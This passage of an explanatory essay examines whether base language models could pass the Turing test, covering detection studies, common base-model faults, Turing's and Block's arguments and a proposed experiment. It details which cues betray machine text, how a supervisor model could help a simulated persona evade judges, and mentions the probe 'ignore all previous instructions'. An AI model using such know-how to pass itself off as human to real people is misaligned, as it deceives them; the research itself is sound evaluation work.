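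The study measured accuracy with d′, which is 0 for guessing. People looking for the human answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. With these scores, a judge with no preference for the first or second answer would be right about 71% of the time against GPT-4 and 55% against GPT-5.

A simple statistical model using 12 features of the text could still separate GPT-4's answers from people's with 98% accuracy, and GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typing errors. With GPT-5, length mattered much less, while dense punctuation and the lack of typing errors became better clues, but many people kept treating a long answer as a sign of AI. Frequent chatbot users were better at identifying the machine's answer because they relied more on punctuation and typing errors.

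Experts who read finished texts have described similar signs. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), which covers nine languages, machine text tended to be generic where people gave names, dates and exact places. It also often contained Markdown, the symbols chatbots use for headings and bold type. A base model prompted with a casual transcript would probably show few of these signs, since it would copy the transcript's loose punctuation and typing errors.

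### Programs as judges of the same games

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave programs 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and asked which conversation had the human witness. The best language models did much better than the people who had played the games, but a persona prompt misled them too:

| Judge | All games | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
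|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The commercial detector GPTZero was more accurate than all the other judges, at 89%, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. But it was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which both language-model judges identified every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models more than machines in general. They note that the best judges are newer than the models they identified and may have been trained on those models' writing.

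These results suggest that a base model might get past GPTZero but not past a judge that follows the meaning of a conversation. Xu and colleagues' tests give some support for the claim about GPTZero, which classified continuations by small base models as human writing. There is no evidence yet that the other kind of judge would catch a base model, because all the language models in these games were post-trained.

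### What readers found wrong with base models' text

The most detailed list of base-model faults comes from a 2021 study by Dou and colleagues, in which ten workers read each of about 1,300 news paragraphs and marked the errors. The table gives the average number of marks for 50 paragraphs by base GPT-3 at a temperature of 1. If several workers marked the same problem, each mark counts. The examples are from the study's guide to the error types.

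| Type of error | Marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves or contradicts the opening | 167 | An article about record growth in China reports that the economy shrank |
| Grammar and usage | 126 | "the positive emoticons in cats" |
| Repetition | 115 | Decluttered spaces that are also free of clutter |
| Incoherence | 97 | A husband draws a map on his wife's cheese toast |
| Self-contradiction | 61 | A mall will furlough staff but won't cut anyone's hours |
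| Common sense | 39 | A spa that stitches dresses |
| Factual error | 14 | Justin Trudeau is prime minister of Japan |
| Arithmetic | 9 | Half of 500,000 followers is 4,000 |

GPT-3 made fewer factual and common-sense errors than the smaller GPT-2 models and was incoherent less often. It was hardly better than the largest GPT-2 at staying on topic. The smallest GPT-2 contradicted itself the least, probably because its text was seldom coherent enough to contain a contradiction. Today's base models are much stronger, so the table is more useful as a list of errors to look for than as an estimate of how often they occur.

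Readers also mark errors that aren't there. One of the researchers rechecked a sample of the marks and estimated that 48% of those on text from GPT-3 at its best setting were justified, compared with only 9% of those on articles by people. A judge who looks for mistakes will therefore think they see some in a human witness too.

Untrained readers commented more on the form of a text than on its content. Clark and colleagues analysed 150 comments from people who had tried and failed to tell GPT-3's passages from human ones. Of the labels they assigned, 47% concerned form and 25% content. Spelling, grammar or punctuation came up in 45 comments, and style or tone in 24. Some judges took spelling and grammar errors as a sign of a human writer, while others took them as a sign of a machine.

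*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) tested which of readers' reasons go with correct answers. Students read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to spot where a language model, usually the base model GPT-2 XL, had taken over from a human writer. They earned five points for the exact sentence and fewer for a late guess. They averaged about 2.5 points when they cited a common-sense error, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction, and 1.8 when they cited grammar, not far above the 1.3 expected from random guessing. Generic writing was also a poor guide, although the experts in the 2025 study listed it as a sign of machine text.

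Recipes were the easiest texts to judge. Each began with a list of ingredients, so a step that added cream was suspicious if cream wasn't on the list. A judge in a chat can similarly check the witness's new messages against earlier ones. Students who received a guide to typical errors and course credit for their points improved with practice, while those who received neither did not.

### The faults as a judge might meet them

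The invented chats below show what a judge might see, based on the older findings and on the stray replies and forgotten aims that Kang and colleagues report in newer base models. Jo is again the judge, and Sam is the base model's character.

A base model can contradict what it said earlier. Jo asks about pets, and Sam mentions a cat called Biscuit. Ten messages later, Jo asks whether Sam would ever get an animal, and Sam replies, "i'd love to but my landlord won't allow it". Many people of Sam's age would say this, so the model gives it a high probability, and it is wrong only because Sam has already mentioned having a cat. That message is still in the document the model is continuing, but the model may give it too little weight. Jo did well not to name the cat in the second question, because naming it would have made a consistent answer more likely.

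A base model can give itself away by forgetting an aim it stated earlier. For example, a model playing Sam says at the start of a 15-minute game that they have to leave soon to meet their sister at the station. At the end, Sam is still chatting about films and hasn't mentioned her again. A judge who reads each reply by itself would miss this, because no single message is wrong.

**A base model may give a straight answer to nonsense.** Suppose Jo asks how many spoons a Tuesday weighs, and Sam answers, "about four i think". Base GPT-3 answered Lacker's nonsense questions in much this way. A person might say the same as a joke, so Jo should ask, "why four?" Most people would then admit they were joking or make the joke sillier, while a base model might explain how much an average spoon weighs.

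**Writing the judge's turn.** A base model can write the judge's next message as part of its own. Jo, the judge, asks how Sam is, and the model, playing Sam, replies, "not bad, you? good thanks, just walking the dog. aw nice, what breed?" It has answered its own question as Jo and then responded as Sam. The software normally cuts the text off at Jo's name, but here the model left the name out. A person would be unlikely to do this by accident, so one such message could be enough to identify the model. It is also the easiest fault to prevent, because a second program could check each message before the judge sees it.

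**A base model can suddenly change genre.** Jo asks whether Sam prefers being outdoors or stuck inside. Sam replies, "Can you work under pressure? Do you meet deadlines?", as if the chat were a careers quiz. Similarly, in Dou and colleagues' study, GPT-3 received a prompt that asked whether the reader preferred fresh air to ringing phones, and continued with "Can you leave work at work?" and several more questions. In another paragraph, about an Apple car, GPT-3 switched to what looks like the headline of a different article.

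A tester can reduce some of these faults by changing the sampling settings, but this may make others worse. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-3 went off topic more often as sampling became more random, and repeated itself more often as sampling became less random.

### Which tests should work better, and which worse

If this account is right, some familiar ways of catching a machine should work less well on a base model than on a post-trained one, and others should work better. The table lists these predictions, but no one has checked any of them in a live test.

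| What the judge does | Expected value against a base model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for an assistant's tone or tidy formatting | Lower | These habits come mainly from post-training |
| Asks for something an assistant would refuse | Lower | A base model has no training in refusing |
| Types "ignore all previous instructions" | Lower | A base model has no training in obeying, so it may treat this as an odd line of chat |
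| Asks an obscure factual question | About the same | Both kinds of model know more than most people |
| Asks whether the witness is a bot | Unclear | A base model may confess, but an example in its prompt could make a denial more likely |
| Sends nonsense, then asks about the answer | Higher | A base model tends to continue in whatever manner the chat has set |
| Returns indirectly to an earlier detail | Higher | A reply can be typical of people in general and still be wrong for this one |
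| Keeps the conversation going | Higher | Aims fade and odd replies lead to odder ones |

The predictions about tone and refusals are weaker for recent base models, whose training data contain a lot of chatbot text. The prediction about earlier details assumes that post-training makes a model better at staying consistent with what it has already said. This seems likely, but none of these studies measured it in a Turing test.

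Obscure questions may stop working against either kind. Kang and colleagues are exploring a version of their tandem model in which the supervisor estimates the probability that someone with Sam's background would know a given fact. It would accept a knowledgeable answer with that probability, and otherwise ask the base model to try again without the fact. Sam would then fail to know things about as often as a real garden-centre worker would.

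An ordinary judge might not use the stronger tests. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, which a base model should handle well. They also tended to base their verdicts on style, which may be its greatest strength. A base model could therefore do well against judges like these but struggle against someone who had read a page about its faults.

An experimenter could test this by using the base and post-trained versions of one model as witnesses and splitting the judges into two groups. One group would be advised to look for an assistant's manner, and the other to return to earlier details and follow up on nonsense. The first group's advice should help more against the post-trained version, and the second group's more against the base version. If both kinds of advice helped equally against both versions, the distinction drawn here would be of little use to judges.

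## What a pass or a failure would show about the Turing test

If a base model won half its games in a fair three-party test, people would still disagree about what the result showed, because they disagree about what the test measures. Turing thought that a machine able to keep up such a conversation had as good a claim to intelligence as a person. The philosopher Ned Block thought that no amount of sensible conversation could show that a machine was intelligent. Jones and Bergen think the test now mainly measures how human a witness seems.

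### Turing's argument

Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so anyone who demanded direct proof of thinking would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. Turing wrote that people usually avoid this by keeping to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". If they accept that a stranger thinks because of how the stranger talks, they need a reason to deny that a machine thinks when it talks just as well.

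One or two good lines would not be enough. Turing imagines an oral exam in which the examiner asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The witness answers that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that a critic could dismiss a machine whose answers were this "satisfactory and sustained".

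Two other passages in Turing's paper come close to describing a base model. Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give "answers that would naturally be given by a man", which is roughly what pretraining rewards. He also explains how a digital computer could imitate a less exact kind of machine. When asked for π, it could choose at random from five numbers between 3.12 and 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and lower probabilities for the rest. A base model picks its next token in the same way.

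Turing did not think that failing the test proved anything, because a machine might think in a way unlike a person's. A person pretending to be a machine would do badly too, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give them away.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) first objected to relying on judges. ELIZA was a very simple program, yet the secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked to talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are. Judges can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

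Block's main argument would apply even if the judges were perfect. He imagined programmers writing down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block held that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it.

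Block considered an estimate that such a machine would have to store 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe, and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. That reply works if Turing's claim is about the meaning of "intelligence", but not if the claim is that passing is good evidence of intelligence in the real world.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the longest test that a machine could physically pass by looking up stored replies. At an ordinary speaking rate, each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. The machine then needs a larger store, which takes longer to search because signals cannot cross it faster than light. Even at an impossibly high density of one bit per Planck volume, the smallest unit of space in physics, the limit is about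 27 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, it is less than six seconds. A machine that passes a five-minute test must therefore be doing something other than looking up its replies.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block differently, arguing that the machine's use of language shows its lack of intelligence, so nobody needs to look inside it.

Shieber's method also shows that a base model is not a lookup table. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama-3.1-405B holds about 6.5 trillion bits. A table of that size would cover about two and a half seconds of conversation, or eight words.

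A weaker form of Block's objection still applies. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but only by using the grandmasters' skill. A critic could say that a base model similarly relays the intelligence of the people who wrote its training data. This is most plausible for small talk, since the web contains so many similar exchanges, and less plausible when a judge asks something new and follows up on the answer.

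Block also describes a machine that is more like a base model. It simulates every particle in a person's body to predict what that person would type. Block thought this machine wouldn't be intelligent either, since it would only be calculating the movements of particles, but offered this more as an opinion than an argument. The simulation would have to reproduce everything that happens in the person's brain, so it is hard to say what the machine would lack. A base model predicts the person's words without simulating the brain, and neither of Block's examples shows whether doing so takes intelligence.

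### A test of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen suggest that in 1950 intelligence may have seemed the hardest human quality to imitate, but no longer does. Few judges in their games tested knowledge or reasoning. In an interview with UC San Diego, Bergen said of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

The test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person and how poorly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. Both ideas change with experience, so a model could pass one year and fail the next without changing.

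Even if this is right, Jones and Bergen argue that tricks such as slang cannot be enough on their own, because the model has to seem more human than about half of the real people it competes with. Their argument isn't quite conclusive, because judges may overrate slang and the human witnesses weren't told to use it. But ELIZA had only tricks and lost most of its games, so a witness evidently also needs some ability to converse.

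*RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models routinely pass the Turing test in casual settings, but that few researchers take this as strong evidence of intelligence.

### What a base model's pass would add

On Jones and Bergen's reading, a pass by a base model would not be very surprising, because pretraining reduces the difference between the model's text and people's, and the test measures how much of that difference a judge can notice. A pass would show that pretraining had made the difference hard for judges to notice.

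But predicting people well may require many of the abilities that people have. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks a witness to add 34957 to 70764. After about 30 seconds, the witness answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721. To give a high probability to answers like this, a model has to be able to add and know which mistakes people make. To predict the witness in the sonnet exam, it has to know something about metre and why a winter's day is an unflattering comparison.

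Both interpretations could be true, since a test can measure exactly what pretraining optimises and still require intelligence. How much a pass shows would depend on what the judges asked. Chatting about someone's day requires little reasoning, so experimenters should report the win rate separately for games where the judge set a problem or kept questioning an answer.

A base model's pass would also rule out the explanation that the model was trained to please people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people like, so an assistant that passes may have learned to please its judges. A base model has had no such training, so its success would have to come from its pretraining data, the prompt and the software around it.

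### What a failure would leave open

Block distinguishes the disposition to do something from the capacity to do it. A paralysed person isn't disposed to act intelligently but still has the capacity. A base model with a poor prompt may be in a similar position. Its chat might turn into a careers quiz, but the same model might do well with a prompt that makes a chat more likely. A failure caused by a poor prompt or too high a temperature would therefore be weak evidence about the model's ability.

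Lost coherence is harder to excuse. If a model repeatedly loses track of its earlier replies despite a good prompt and sensible settings, it lacks an ability that people rely on in every conversation, though the failure might appear only in long chats.

An experimenter could go back to the message that made the judge suspicious and have the model write it again 20 times. If 19 of the new replies were fine, the model had probably been unlucky. If most had the same fault, trying a different prompt would help show whether the prompt or the model was responsible.

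### If the base model beat the assistant

Suppose the base version of a model won more games than its post-trained version, although the post-trained version was much better at answering questions and completing tasks. This would suggest that usefulness and humanlikeness are different qualities, and that post-training had made the model more useful but less humanlike. If the Turing test measured general intelligence, the same result would mean that post-training had probably made the model less intelligent, which is hard to believe.

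Kang and colleagues argue that training a model to be an assistant makes it worse at simulating people. They think assistants are about as poorly suited to simulating people as base models are to being assistants. If the base model did better than the assistant in a live test, that would show the difference is large enough for judges to notice.

An assistant that did worse than a base model might still be able to write like a person. The experimenters might have found a better prompt for the base model. The judges might also have rejected the assistant for being too polite and well informed, which is the kind of prejudice Block worried about.

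### Can a win rate be too high?

Kang and colleagues doubt that Turing would have accepted a 70% win rate as a pass, because judges who pick the machine as the human that often can tell the two apart and are only mislabelling them. If the judges reversed every verdict, they would be right 70% of the time.

Kang and colleagues would instead train a classifier on large sets of real and simulated replies, and update it whenever the simulator changed. The classifier would then easily detect a machine that won by always giving the most convincing kind of reply, because real people's replies vary more.

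The best reply is that Turing asked whether the interrogator would identify the players correctly, not whether the machine's text would match people's statistically. A judge who is confidently wrong has still failed to identify the human. Jones and Bergen add that people differ in how human they seem. An unusually charming person who played 150 games against randomly chosen opponents might also win 70% of them.

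Two definitions in Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, make the disagreement clearer. Under the first, a machine passes if:

P(the judge is right) ≤ 1/2 + ε

Here ε is a small margin chosen in advance. A machine with a 70% win rate easily passes under the first definition, because the judge is right only 30% of the time. The second definition requires the machine's replies to have almost the same probabilities as the target's in any context, so this machine would fail it. Mitropolsky and colleagues note that there is no good way to test the second definition directly, because there can be infinitely many contexts. Having a judge choose the questions makes the problem manageable.

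Even a win rate of 50% doesn't prove that a base model's text closely matches people's. Suppose the text is obviously not human in one game in six, and the model loses all of those games but wins 60% of the others. Its overall win rate would be exactly 50%. Jones and Bergen asked judges how confident they were, and such ratings could help reveal this pattern.

### Long tests and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

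Some critics dismiss five-minute passes and would count only a test that lasts hours and uses expert judges. They argue that an expert with enough time can set any task that people can do in writing, such as learning an invented card game and then playing it. The judge would identify a machine that did much worse than a person, so passing would require a very wide range of abilities.

The evidence so far doesn't show that more time helps judges. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, nor were those who knew more about language models. But the judges were paid volunteers, and their results may not apply to an expert with two hours.

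The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on a test of this kind. Kurzweil says that a computer will pass by the end of 2029, and Kapor says that it won't. According to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, making 24 hours of interviews in all. The judges then decide whether each candidate is human and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must:

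- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human
- have a median rank at least as high as those of two or more of the people

The interviews are demanding, but three judges are very few. If each judge had a 70% chance of catching the computer, it would still fool at least two of them about 22% of the time, though it would also have to pass the ranking test. The rules call for at least three trials per session, which could reduce the role of luck, but they don't specify how to combine the results.

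A two-hour interview would be hard for a base model. It would send about 88 messages at the rate typical of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. If each message had a 1% chance of containing an obvious giveaway, the model would have about a 10% chance of making at least one in 15 minutes and a 59% chance in two hours. The real risk might be higher, since one odd reply can lead to others.

A longer test isn't always fairer, however. Block points out that people get bored, misread questions and ramble, and that few could pass a test lasting ninety years. A long test needs human witnesses to sit through the same interviews, as the bet requires.

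### A test that could decide

A decisive experiment would test the base and post-trained versions of one model in identical three-party games, with the same message delays and length limits.

The experimenters would first choose the prompts in practice games with people who took no part in the final test. Otherwise luck could make a prompt look much better than it was. If they tried ten prompts in 20 games each, and every prompt had a true win rate of 45%, the highest-scoring prompt would win about 62% of its games on average. Both versions should get the same number of attempts, so that neither benefits from more effort.

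They would also fix the sampling settings in advance, publish them with the prompts, and show the judge the first reply every time.

Each group of judges would also need some games against a weak control such as ELIZA. If ELIZA's true win rate were 23%, as in the five-minute games, about 25 games would probably be enough to confirm that the judges could catch it. A small base model with the same prompt would be a more demanding control.

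One group of judges would be ordinary people playing short games, and the other would be experts playing for an hour or two. The experts should know the typical faults of base models and earn a bonus for correct verdicts. They could also practise on a different base model. If they practised on the model under test, they would be harder to fool, but the test would answer a different question because they could learn that model's particular habits.

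The number of games depends on how small a shortfall the experimenters want to detect. Suppose they test whether a model's win rate is below 50%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, and want an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p. The number of games they need is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p)]²

This gives about 150 games for p = 0.40 and about 620 for p = 0.45, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of games. The Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* had only 36 games. Its judges gave 178 verdicts during these games, but repeated verdicts from the same game don't count as separate games.

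The experimenters could also reverse the test and require evidence that the win rate was above 45%, though they would still need the control. A model with a true win rate of 50% would again need about 620 games for an 80% chance of success, and it would have to win at least 300 of them.

With ordinary judges, 620 five-minute games for each version would make 1,240 in total, not many more than the 1,023 that Jones and Bergen analysed. Games with expert judges would take far more time. Even 150 two-hour games for each version would take 600 hours from the judges and another 600 from the human witnesses. A realistic plan would therefore measure the result for ordinary judges precisely and the result for experts more roughly.

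The results could support quite different conclusions:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The base model passes with ordinary judges but not with experts | It writes like a person, but has faults that skilled questioning can expose |
| The base model passes and the post-trained version does not | Post-training left signs of a machine that the persona prompt could not hide |
| The post-trained version passes and the base model does not | Following instructions and keeping to a role matter more than a natural style |
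| Both pass with both groups | Either kind of model can imitate people well enough for these judges |
| The weak control also passes | The judges were not paying attention or could not do the task, so the other results show little |
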